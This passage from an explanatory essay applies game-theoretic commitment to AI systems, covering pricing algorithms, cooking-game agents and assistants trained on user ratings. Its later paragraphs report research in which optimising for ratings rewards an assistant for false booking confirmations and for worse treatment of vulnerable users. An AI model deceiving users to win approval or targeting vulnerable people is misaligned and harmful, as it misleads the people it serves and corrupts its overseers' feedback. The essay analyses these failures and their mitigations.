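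These theorems are about algorithms, and people may be harder to exploit in this way. In the memory model that Cranford and colleagues used for the Insider Attack Game, recent outcomes count for more than old ones, so a person would probably notice sooner that Middle had started to yield rewards. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) shows that planning the best exploitation is also computationally intractable in general, but this offers limited protection because a simple plan like the one in the example needs hardly any computation.

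Pricing software is a more practical example of commitment. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of the research, summarizes two models by the economists Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay. In one, retailers set prices at different speeds. In the other, they choose algorithms that react to rivals' prices, and they update the algorithms less often than the prices. Prices rise above ordinary competitive levels in both models, and this depends on a credible commitment to a price or an algorithm for a while. The effect is stronger when one retailer has faster software than its rival.

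A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Two retailers have no costs, and the number of units each sells is 12, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. The first changes its price once a week, and the second has software that responds within minutes.

| | First retailer's price | Second retailer's price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both set prices at the same time | 4 | 4 | 32 and 32 |
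| Software picks the most profitable reply | 4.29 | 4.07 | 32.1 and 33.2 |
| Software matches the first price | 6 | 6 | 36 and 36 |

The first retailer knows that the second retailer's software will always match its price, so undercutting would win no customers. It therefore raises its price to 6, the price a single owner of both shops would choose. The second retailer could then earn 40.5 by dropping its price to 4.5, but only if it overrode its own software. The retailers need no secret agreement, and their customers pay 50% more than they would if both retailers set their prices at the same time. In security games, the leader gains from commitment at the attacker's expense or at nobody's, but here the leader and the follower both gain at the expense of customers, who are not players in the game.

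An AI agent can also commit to a strategy by accident. In a circular kitchen in the cooking game, the agents trained without human data usually kept moving in one direction and repeatedly collided with their human partners until the people gave way. An agent that cannot adapt makes the person the follower. The agent trained with a human model sometimes kept to its own route and sometimes adjusted to its partner's. The joint score can look good even when the agent is a poor partner, if the person does all the adapting.

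### Users are not attackers

A defender who distrusts every forecast can fall back on maximin and still have a reasonable patrol, but an assistant that assumed the worst possible user behind each request would refuse most of them. Some users are attackers, so a worst-case policy makes sense for the few requests that could cause great harm. For all other requests, it is more useful to prepare for a range of habits and preferences, as the agent trained on many conventions does.

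The follower's welfare also matters when the follower is a user, whereas harm to the attacker doesn't count against a patrol policy. An AI company's measure of success, such as ratings or time spent, takes the place of the defender's payoff, and a policy can raise it by making users worse off. An error in the human model can then help the company. If the model wrongly treats approval as a sign of benefit, the false booking confirmations will look like good service.

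Data on human responses are much easier to collect for AI systems than in security, since a popular assistant can gather millions of responses in a day. This removes most of the random error in a model of human responses, but not the problem that Sinha and colleagues identified, because responses to the current policy may reveal little about responses to a different one. Companies can address this problem by giving small groups of users different versions of a system and comparing the results. They can repeat these trials every week, but they will find only the effects they measure, and a short trial will miss harm that takes months to appear.

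An AI system also applies the same policy to all its users. If an assistant has 100 million users and treats 98% of them well, the other 2% are two million people. An average rating will hardly reflect their treatment, and in the experiment by Williams and colleagues the average rose as the treatment of such a minority got worse. A human adviser who misjudges people affects only their own clients, whereas a widely used model repeats an error wherever the same situation comes up.

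These differences strengthen the case for detailed human models in some ways. A system without an explicit model of people still acts on assumptions about them. In the cooking game, agents trained with copies of themselves played as if people would play like the copies. An assistant that can predict a misunderstanding can prevent it, and one that can recognize a vulnerable user can take more care. Simulated people also let researchers test a policy before anyone is exposed to it. Williams and colleagues used them partly because running their experiment on real users would have been costly and ethically difficult.

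The case for limits is that the same predictions serve both purposes. The model could target a dependent user because it could recognize one, and better models of individuals will make targeting easier. Detailed predictions may also add less than they seem to. MATCH, for instance, did almost as well as the SUQR policy once it used SUQR's simple description of what attracts people to a target. A developer could similarly use a rough model of common errors to design a system that tolerates them, without forecasting what each user will do.

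Limiting what a system optimizes looks more promising than limiting what it can predict, because a capable language model will infer a lot about a user from the conversation alone. Williams and colleagues note that paid raters are harder to target than users because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it. Training on paid raters' ratings would remove much of the reward for treating vulnerable users differently. It would not stop deception that works on everyone, such as the false booking confirmations, because a rater who cannot see the failed booking is as easy to fool as a user. To prevent that deception, the developer would have to show raters the booking tool's output or ask users for ratings only after they have tried to travel.
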